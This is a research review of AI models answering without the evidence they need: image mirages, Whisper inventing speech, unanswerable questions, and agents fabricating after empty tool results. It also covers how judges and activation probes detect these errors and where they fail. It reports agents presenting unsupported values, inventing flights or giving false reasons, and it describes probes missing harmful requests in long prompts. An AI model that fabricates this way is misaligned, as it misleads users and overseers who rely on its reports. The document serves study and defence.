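Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely the model takes each image $v$ to be, given the question $q$. Suppose 60 percent of the moles in the training images for a question are melanomas. A model that fills in an image this way and reads it correctly will answer "melanoma" 60 percent of the time when it gets no image. Very few moles are melanomas, but people are more likely to photograph and publish the ones that are. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro gave so many serious diagnoses.

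A model that had only learned which answers tend to follow which questions would give the same result. If $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ matches the training images, the integral equals $p(a \mid q)$, the probability of the answer given the question alone. We therefore cannot tell from counts of diagnoses whether the model forms anything like an image.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They wanted to find cases in which a model receives an image but answers without relying on it. The output alone doesn't reveal this, so they asked each question with and without the image and labeled the answer given with the image:

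- It was "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words.
- It was "non-mirage-like" if the model, when the image was missing, had said that it was unsure or could not answer without it.
- It was "ambiguous", and left out, if the model had answered confidently both times but differently.

These labels are only a rough guide, because a model that reads an X-ray correctly still gets the "mirage-like" label if it would have guessed the right answer without the image.

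The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the label from the model's activations. A linear probe computes

$$p(\text{mirage-like} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. To keep the probe from just learning the topic of the question, they had another model rephrase each question four times. They trained on pairs in which the image and the meaning were the same but one phrasing led to a mirage-like answer and the other did not.

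The table compares the probes with a classifier given only the text of the answers. The probe figures are for the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, linear probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis, text only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, linear probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
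| Qwen, text only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The probes did better than the text classifier in every column, although the difference was only 1.3 points for Ovis on MedXpertQA. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about mirages that the wording does not. Probes on attention heads scored somewhat higher, but those scores are the best test results among all heads and layers, so they are higher than they would be on new data.

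Another type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached up to 98 percent. But its task was much easier, because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image and the probe used activations from that condition.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text without using visual information. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. They expect text clues to be enough for long, informative questions, and false images to appear when a short question suggests a typical picture.

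Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, which has short questions about radiology images. A language model judged that 98 percent of its mirage-like examples could not be answered without the image, compared with 58 percent for MMMU-Pro and 50 percent for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question text raised the probability Ovis gave to the correct answer $a^*$:

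$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_{\varnothing}),$$

where $Q_{\varnothing}$ is an empty question such as "What is the answer?" The average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. In other words, the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but only 0.66 times as likely on VQA-RAD.

These results fit the proposal, but they don't show that any false image exists inside the model. VQA-RAD also differs from the other benchmarks in subject and answer format, and many of its questions have yes-or-no answers, so answers given with and without the image often agree by chance. One test went against a simple version of the idea. If the two kinds of mirage were mixed together on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, separating the questions that need an image from those that don't should have made the probes more accurate, but it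 did not. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may differ on which questions need an image. They call the two kinds a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the activations and seeing how the answers change. If the hypothesis is right, removing text clues from training data would reduce only one kind of mirage.

### Whether models use the images they receive

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus takes the Phantom-0 paper as a sign that many jobs requiring visual understanding are safe until entirely new techniques arrive. Asadi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from good guessing. They do not claim that models never use images.

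A model's score without images shows how well the questions can be answered from the text alone. It doesn't show whether the model uses images when it has them. A blindfolded person asked "What color is the banana?" would usually be right, but would still look at the banana without the blindfold. To find out whether a model uses an image, a researcher has to ask questions that can't be answered from the text, or change the image and see whether the answer changes.

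B-Clean, Asadi and colleagues' method for cleaning benchmarks, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left only 23 to 26 percent of the questions in the three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions may have been sound, because three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate 49 percent. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models, it flagged 61 percent of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70 percent expected from random guessing. It flagged 17.5 percent of open-ended questions, where random guesses are rarely correct.

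The remaining questions are still informative because every model had failed them without the image. With the image, the three models answered 67 to 73 percent of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so they must have used it. They got 39 to 52 percent right on MedXpertQA-MM, but 15 to 23 percent on MicroVQA, which is about what guessing would give. The cleaning selects questions whose text misleads the models, and on MicroVQA, seeing the image rarely led them to the right answer.

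Ahmed and colleagues found the same variation among tasks when they asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer 4,751 questions with and without images. The table gives the average for some of the tasks.

| Questions about | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image | Said the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 43% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 49% |
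| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% | 36% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| Medical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 3% |

The models clearly read documents and signs. They gained little from microscope images, either because they could infer the answers from the questions or because they could not interpret the images. When those images were removed, the models rarely mentioned it. Question format explains much of this silence, since multiple-choice questions prompt a model to pick an option. The figures are approximate because answer length was limited, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79 percent of the questions without images.

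Text clues can also account for a much smaller part of a score. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested models on four-option questions that require combining text with images or sound. Given only the text, the models averaged 16 points above chance. Given all the inputs, they scored about 45 to 55 points above chance, so text clues explain roughly a third of that margin.

A model that uses an image may still use it poorly. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced some of the text in questions with pictures of the same things, and every model became less accurate. Adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so longer inputs did not cause the drop. Most of the loss came from failures to recognize what the natural pictures showed.

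Some models ignore their images. *NepOOC-M* (2026) trained models to detect news captions that misrepresent their photographs. One scored 94.6 percent with the photographs, and a version that read only the captions scored 94.7. *NepOOC-M* also tested the first model with photographs swapped between captions and with black images, and concluded that it did not depend on the photographs. Similarly, the medical model kept all its correct answers when a cat photograph replaced every X-ray. Both tests changed the images but not the text, so they give direct evidence that the models ignored the images, whereas a high score without images is only indirect evidence.

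### Newer models

The Phantom-0 rates are for models that have since been replaced, and mirage rates may fall as models improve. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL with blank and wrong images, the rate fell as model size increased, from 45.0 percent with 7 billion parameters to 38.6 percent with 32 billion and 28.1 percent with 72 billion. *IMCBench* (2026) also suggests that larger models get more from medical images. Among the models it tested on medical conversations with and without images, Claude Opus 4.6 made the most use of the images when giving safety advice.

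Anthropic now tests for a related error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 91.8 percent. Their failure rates of 6 to 8 percent are far below the Phantom-0 rates, but the prompts differ and cover more than images. The results show that a developer can make this kind of error much less common, but they can't be used to estimate how often the same models would describe a missing X-ray. Anthropic also reported that hallucination in general had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

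Models have also become better at understanding images. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, leading models until recently had trouble reading an analog clock or counting the items in a picture, and the text of a question helps little with either task. However, benchmarks with many text clues are still in use. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists MMMU-Pro among the tests on which Claude Opus 5 beat all other models. Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between scores with and without images, which would show how much of such a lead depends on the images.

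## Silent audio, missing premises and gaps in documents

Speech recognizers and text-only language models also give answers when the evidence is missing. Researchers have counted invented text in transcripts of real conversations and tested models on inputs designed to lack the evidence. Only the counts show how often the error occurs in ordinary recordings.

### Invented sentences in real recordings

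Whisper is a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it for their paper *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Each recording contained about one sentence, and the average length was 10 seconds.

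The researchers ran every recording twice, because the text Whisper invented tended to change between runs. They looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. It typically followed an accurate transcript of the actual speech. For example, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after "Cinderella danced with the prince and..."

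Of the transcripts with invented text, the researchers classed 38 percent as harmful. Some 19 percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 percent contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8 percent contained "false authority". False authority includes both fake web addresses and invented lines thanking viewers, so some of these harms are mild.

Nobody chose these recordings to make Whisper fail, so the audit can estimate how often Whisper invents text. Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search could not give a failure rate, because it kept only the images that fooled the network. The two runs on nearly 40 hours of audio produced 312 transcripts with invented text, or about four per hour of audio in each run. That rate applies to the spring 2023 version of Whisper and to American interviews cut into single sentences. Even for those it is probably too low,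 because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

Silence is linked to invented text, but less strongly than a comparison between groups of speakers suggests. Speakers with aphasia were silent or barely audible for 41 percent of their recordings, compared with 15 percent for other speakers, and Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of their recordings, compared with 1.2 percent. But within the aphasia group, the silent share was 42.4 percent in recordings with invented text and 40.6 percent in the rest. In a regression that also accounted for age, number of words and other traits, the coefficient for the silent share was 0.951. Going from 15 to 41 percent silence therefore multiplies the odds of invented text by $e^{0.951 \times 0.26}$, or about 1.3. Ten extra spoken words multiply the odds by about 1.75.

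When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since Whisper had invented text for 125 of the 187 in both earlier runs, and the researchers credit an update to Whisper. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies made no comparable errors on the same recordings. The researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and a competitor's service might fail on others.

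Schellmann (2024), a journalist and co-author of the study, also drew on interviews to report on text that Whisper invented. Such reports show that the problem reaches users, but we can't tell from them how often it happens without a count of the transcripts that were fine.

### Clips without speech

The correct transcript of a clip without speech is empty, so any text is an error. Error rates in the tests below are far higher than 1.4 percent. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on noises and natural sounds. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3 percent of the clips, often a subtitle phrase or a marker for applause. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*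 (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9 percent for the same version on a different set of clips. These rates differ too much for either to serve as Whisper's general error rate on non-speech audio.

*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, reports the same error in four other recognizers, which wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of a set of noise files. The paper's own system, which learned to estimate how uncertain the signal was, did so for 4.5 percent.

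Aparin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could help detect when Whisper would invent text, using activations from its encoder, the part of the network that processes sound. By adjusting those activations, they cut the rate of invented text from 86.9 to 27.3 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 percent without such a loss, by changing particular attention heads. A simpler fix is to delete phrases that Whisper often invents, but this can also remove words that someone really said, such as "thank you".

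Errors could also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, so training on a model's transcripts does not always pass on the problem in full.

### Questions without enough information

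If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose for a dog without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on opinion. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

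The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions for which the model declined to answer, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem. Another language model graded the responses, with 88 percent accuracy on a human-labeled sample. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

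Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24 percent, even on mathematics and science questions, the reasoning models' specialty. The models often made up the missing facts. Giving s1.1 more time to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention didn't change on one dataset and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. All these models are old, so the numbers don't describe current systems.

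The reasoning models often detected the problem, and their written reasoning contained more doubt than their final answers. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes the same pattern in questions with a missing premise. Reasoning models often identified the gap early but did not settle on that conclusion, and their responses were two to four times as long as their responses to complete questions. Non-reasoning models gave shorter responses and identified the gap quickly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when they don't abstain from answering.

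Different instructions or training can reduce the error. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall without causing many more false abstentions. The main result of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), stated in its title, suggests that the harm comes from how developers train reasoning rather than from reasoning itself.

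### Lines removed from a document

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find what is missing from a document. They gave each model an original text and a copy with about 10 percent of the lines deleted, and asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 examples are poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, and average about 5,000 tokens.

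The score is F1, which penalizes both missed lines and wrongly listed ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly listed lines}}{\text{lines listed} + \text{lines missing}}$$

If a poem is missing 10 lines and a model lists 12, and 8 of those are right, the model's F1 score is 16/22, or 73 percent. The table shows 5 of the 14 models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
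| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 30.4% |

A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two texts line by line. The models also found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, three models scored nearly 99.5 percent, compared with between 30 and 74 percent on deleted lines.

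The researchers suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer look up relevant parts of its input. A deleted line, unlike an added one, leaves no position in the input for attention to find. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Llama 4 Maverick's average score rose from 40.2 to 62.1 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, without reasoning, rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent. The result fits the explanation, but the marker also makes the task easier by showing the model where the gaps are. Even with markers, Claude scored only 64.9 percent on code changes, so unmarked gaps explain only part of the difficulty.

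A June 2026 copy of AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists 71.2 percent as the top score, but its leaderboard covers only the original 14 models. Some newer evidence comes from *No More Free Lunch* (2026), in which Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks. One task was based on AbsenceBench and kept the two texts in the same order. It belonged to a group of 12 tasks whose average score fell only from 0.91 to 0.79 as inputs grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. A harder version shuffled the pieces of both texts, so with 100 pieces in each, a model may need up to 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. This version belonged to a group of 10 tasks whose average fell from 0.85 to 0.51. These are group averages, not scores for finding deletions, but they suggest that such tasks become much harder when the order no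 longer helps.

### Empty results from tools

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database search, and use the results. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when those results are unusable. They wrote 1,024 requests for facts available only through a tool, such as an account balance or a patient's blood test. For each request, they forced the model to call the tool and returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason.

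The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 requests the tools were meant to handle. The system prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| Tool result | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | OK | 14.0% |
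| Empty | OK | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |

When the tool signaled a failure, the model always reported it accurately. When the tool signaled success, the model made more errors if the result contained something else in place of the answer than if it was empty. Similarly, images that resemble the training data are harder for detectors than blank ones. The errors included repeating a corrupted value as if it were the balance, so not all of them involved invented values.

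The overall rate was 14.1 percent. It fell to 0.87 percent when Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Instructions to check the result that didn't include these labels reduced it only to between 4.5 and 6.5 percent. But every result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the new instruction would make the model abstain when a result was usable.

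An error message also requires a tool that can detect its own failure, and *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 of 192 agent runs ended with a query that returned no rows. The agents tried a different search term in only 11 of these runs, without success. Most answers expressed some caution, but in eight runs one model made up figures such as "5 to 7 million engineers".

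*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a worse case from a test of a deployed flight-booking agent. The search never ran, but the agent listed two flights with plausible flight numbers and prices in points. When the user raised the price limit, it added three more invented flights. A version that passed search results directly to the user would have shown an empty table, and the user could have tried again.

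Agents may also act without the evidence they need. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld a necessary record in 43 cases, and three models each acted anyway in 20 to 23 of them. Gathering the relevant tool responses in one place reduced this to between 13 and 18 cases.

### A suppressed "can't answer" response

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and proposed an explanation for some invented answers. They found features, active by default, that favor an "I can't answer" response. Features that respond to familiar people and things switch these default features off, so the model answers a question about a famous athlete but refuses one about an unfamiliar name. The researchers suggest that the model invents an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact in question. When they artificially activated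 the familiarity features, the model invented facts about an unknown person, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

This could explain some errors on questions with missing premises. A question about a dog and a common drug contains only familiar terms, which might suppress the refusal even though the dog's weight is missing. But the experiments tested knowledge about named people and things, not questions with deleted facts.

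The circuit explains the tool results less well. Every account and patient in Sethi and colleagues' test was fictional, so the model could not have recognized them, and the reported status made the largest difference. An "OK" status may also suppress the refusal, but that is a further assumption. Reasoning models that note a missing premise but answer anyway also need another explanation, because they have already detected the gap. The circuit has little to do with AbsenceBench, where the model has all the evidence and must compare two texts.

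### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

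$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With the 4-point penalty that Kang, Setlur and colleagues used for classifiers, the model should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few new tests for invented answers would leave the incentive in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can have the same effect.

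The best support comes from Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The model became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The two other reasoning models are less direct evidence, because they learned mainly by imitating worked solutions. Grading could also explain why a model expresses doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer, since usually only the final answer is scored.

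Other results point to gaps in the training data. Tülu 3's abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in an earlier training stage, when the model learned from example answers and received no rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions. A guess at an unanswerable question also can't earn a point for being correct, so the incentive to guess must carry over from answerable questions.

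Whisper's errors on silence probably come more from missing training examples than from rewards for guessing. The usual measure for speech recognizers compares each transcript with words that someone said, so it doesn't measure performance on clips without speech. A similar gap in training allows mirages. Grading probably doesn't explain the low scores on AbsenceBench, since a model loses points for each wrong guess about which lines are missing.

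### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

The circuit resembles Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, which holds that a classifier rejects an image because it lacks familiar features. In both cases, familiar content can hide that something else is missing. But static is unlike the training data, while a question with a missing premise may consist entirely of ordinary sentences. Such a question is more like an X-ray of the wrong patient, where each part looks normal but the parts don't fit together.

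An ordinary image classifier also has no way to decline, even when the input is a black frame. Whisper can return an empty transcript and a chat model can write "I don't know", so their errors come from failing to use an option they have. This may be why one extra instruction, which an image classifier couldn't follow, was so effective in Sethi and colleagues' test.

The argument about grading doesn't transfer directly either. Standard classifier training penalizes a confident mistake much more than a low-confidence one, so on familiar data a classifier minimizes its expected loss by outputting the true probabilities.

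## What reviewers and automated monitors can and cannot detect

A doctor may see only a model's report, or both the report and the X-ray it is based on. A monitoring program can also read the model's internal activations. Each extra source helps detect some invalid inputs, but none reliably reveals that an image of the expected type is the wrong one, such as another patient's X-ray.

### Checking the output alone

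A reviewer who sees only the output must judge from the text whether the model used an image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with images and those they wrote without them.

Step-by-step reasoning does not solve this. A model may pick pneumonia from clues in the question, then write that the X-ray shows a shadow in the left lung and present pneumonia as its conclusion. Asadi and colleagues report that models answering without images often described an image that fitted their answer and did not mention using such clues. They also warn that a model may rely on images in one field and ignore them in another, so good results on photographs are no reason to trust its reports on X-rays.

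Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little a fluent answer reveals. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests with a missing image, $m$ the share of those that the model answers anyway, and $a$ the share of valid requests that it answers. The chance that an answered request had no image is

$$P(\text{missing} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)\,a}.$$

Suppose 1 percent of requests are missing their image and the model answers every request that has one. If it also answers 60 percent of the requests without an image, which is near the low end of the Phantom-0 results, then seeing that the model answered only lowers the chance that the image was missing from 1 percent to 0.6 percent.

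Software might notice differences in wording that people miss, but the text-only classifier that Ben-Levi and colleagues tested was often little better than guessing.

### Checking the output against the input

Ahmed and colleagues compared two automated judges. The text-only judge, GPT-4o-mini, received only the response and checked it for any sign that the image was missing. The image-aware judge, GPT-5.5, also received the question, a short caption of the image and the type of input. Two people labeled 420 responses to blank and wrong images without knowing the judges' verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements.

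The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which judge and people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The reported error rates imply that the image-aware judge agreed with the human labels in about 83.5 percent of cases, compared with 55.6 percent expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.628. The text-only judge agreed in about 73.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.468.

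| Image shown | Cases in which the two people disagreed | Kappa, text-only judge | Kappa, image-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 13 of 140 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Same-domain wrong | 46 of 140 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated | 40 of 140 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Both judges did well on blank images, where the response usually either mentions the problem or doesn't. With wrong images, it is often hard to tell whether the model mistook the image for the right one or simply described what it showed. Most of the disagreements between the two people were about this. The sample deliberately included many responses on which the judges had disagreed, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary cases.

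Both judges caught about 96 percent of the mirages that people identified, but about 40 percent of the image-aware judge's mirage verdicts were wrong, as were 52 percent of the text-only judge's. In one case a model correctly replied that the picture was completely black, and the text-only judge counted this as an invented description.

Such errors can reverse a comparison between models. One retrained model had a higher mirage rate than the original according to the image-aware judge (51.4 percent against 44.8), but a lower rate according to human labels (22.4 percent against 39.4). Part of the disagreement came from unreadable responses, which the judge's rules counted as mirages. When the researchers counted them the same way, the judge's kappa rose to 0.837. Giving the judge the actual images changed only 2.1 percent of 12,000 verdicts, so the captions were not the main weakness.

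A reviewer at work has a harder task than this judge, because nobody tells the reviewer that the image is the wrong one.

### Reading internal activations

A probe can detect information that the output does not contain. *CLOSE* (2026) asked a vision-language model how likely each object it had mentioned was to be real. Among objects with similar stated probabilities, the small remaining differences in probability separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the model's activations raised the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.86.

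Finding evidence in a model's activations does not prove that the model used it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) describes cases where a vision-language model answered incorrectly even though a probe could extract the necessary visual evidence from its activations.

There is also a limit that no probe can overcome. Let $W$ record whether an X-ray belongs to the right patient, $X$ be everything the model receives, and $H$ be its activations. Since the model computes $H$ from $X$ alone,

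$$I(W; H) \le I(W; X).$$

If nothing in the X-ray or the question identifies the patient, the model's activations contain no information about the patient's identity either. A probe therefore can't recover the identity from them, however well its developers train it.

Even when the question gives some indication of the right image, a probe may miss a mismatch. Ahmed and colleagues built a support gate from a model's internal representations of the question and the image. The gate accepted 92.6 percent of valid images, none of the blank ones, 18.6 percent of unrelated ones and 54.4 percent of wrong images from the same domain. A reviewer who saw only that its overall AUROC was 0.917 and that its scores were well calibrated on average would not know that it accepted more than half of the same-domain wrong images.

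### Probes under distribution shift

Most studies of how probes handle unfamiliar data concern problems other than missing evidence, such as unanswerable questions, false answers or harmful requests. They are still relevant because a probe trained to detect one kind of missing evidence may have to detect another.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes to tell whether a passage contained the answer to a question. Accuracy was about 90 percent on the training dataset but varied widely on others. The probes did well on equations with an undefined variable but poorly on questions about whether the model knew a named person.

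In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with six models. The questions lacked a necessary fact, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or had no known answer. *TriLens* (2026) compares three probes for invented answers on four datasets. The table gives average AUROC, with a range across models for the test by Kamiński and colleagues.

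| Probe | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiński and colleagues | 0.94–0.98 | 0.72–0.83 |
| *TriLens* | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

The drop is sometimes small. In *TriLens*, the score fell by only 0.06, and all 12 transfers between datasets scored at least 0.79. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that most of its transfers scored between 0.75 and 0.93 when the probe had both the question and the answer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples, which raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 when a probe moved from one collection of mathematics problems to an easier one.

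A change of format can hurt a probe's performance more than a change of topic. Kamiński and colleagues applied probes trained on single questions to conversations in which a user supplied the necessary facts one at a time. In the middle and late layers, where the probes normally worked best, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. Scores below 0.5 mean that the probes tended to rank complete requests as less complete than incomplete ones. Probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that only counted the user's words reached 0.91.

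A monitor can also miss a harmful request because the prompt is long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7 percent of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1 percent in very long ones. This can happen because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones in the average. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 899,900 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with only harmless tokens.

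The researchers then designed a probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens. It missed only 3.0 percent of the long cases, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The new probe still missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several messages. Sending the requests with inconclusive probe results, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model produced fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone.

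### Thresholds that stop working

A probe can keep ranking inputs well and still fail because its threshold no longer fits the data. Kamiński and colleagues set a probe's threshold using other datasets, then used the probe to decide when a model should decline to answer. For the two models they analyzed in detail, the probe made the model decline 94 to 99 percent of mathematics questions and none of the questions about passages, although half the questions in each set had answers. Within each dataset, the probe still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure gave better results than the probe on all four models they tested.

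Updating a language model can also change how often a probe flags harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

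If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the share above a threshold $T$ is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - \mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With $\mu = 0$, $s = 1$ and $T = 2.33$, the share is 1 percent. If an update raises every score by 1.3, it becomes 15 percent. Harmful prompts move up by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

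Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to within 4 percent of its target, on average, by rescoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold. This method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must still resemble real traffic.

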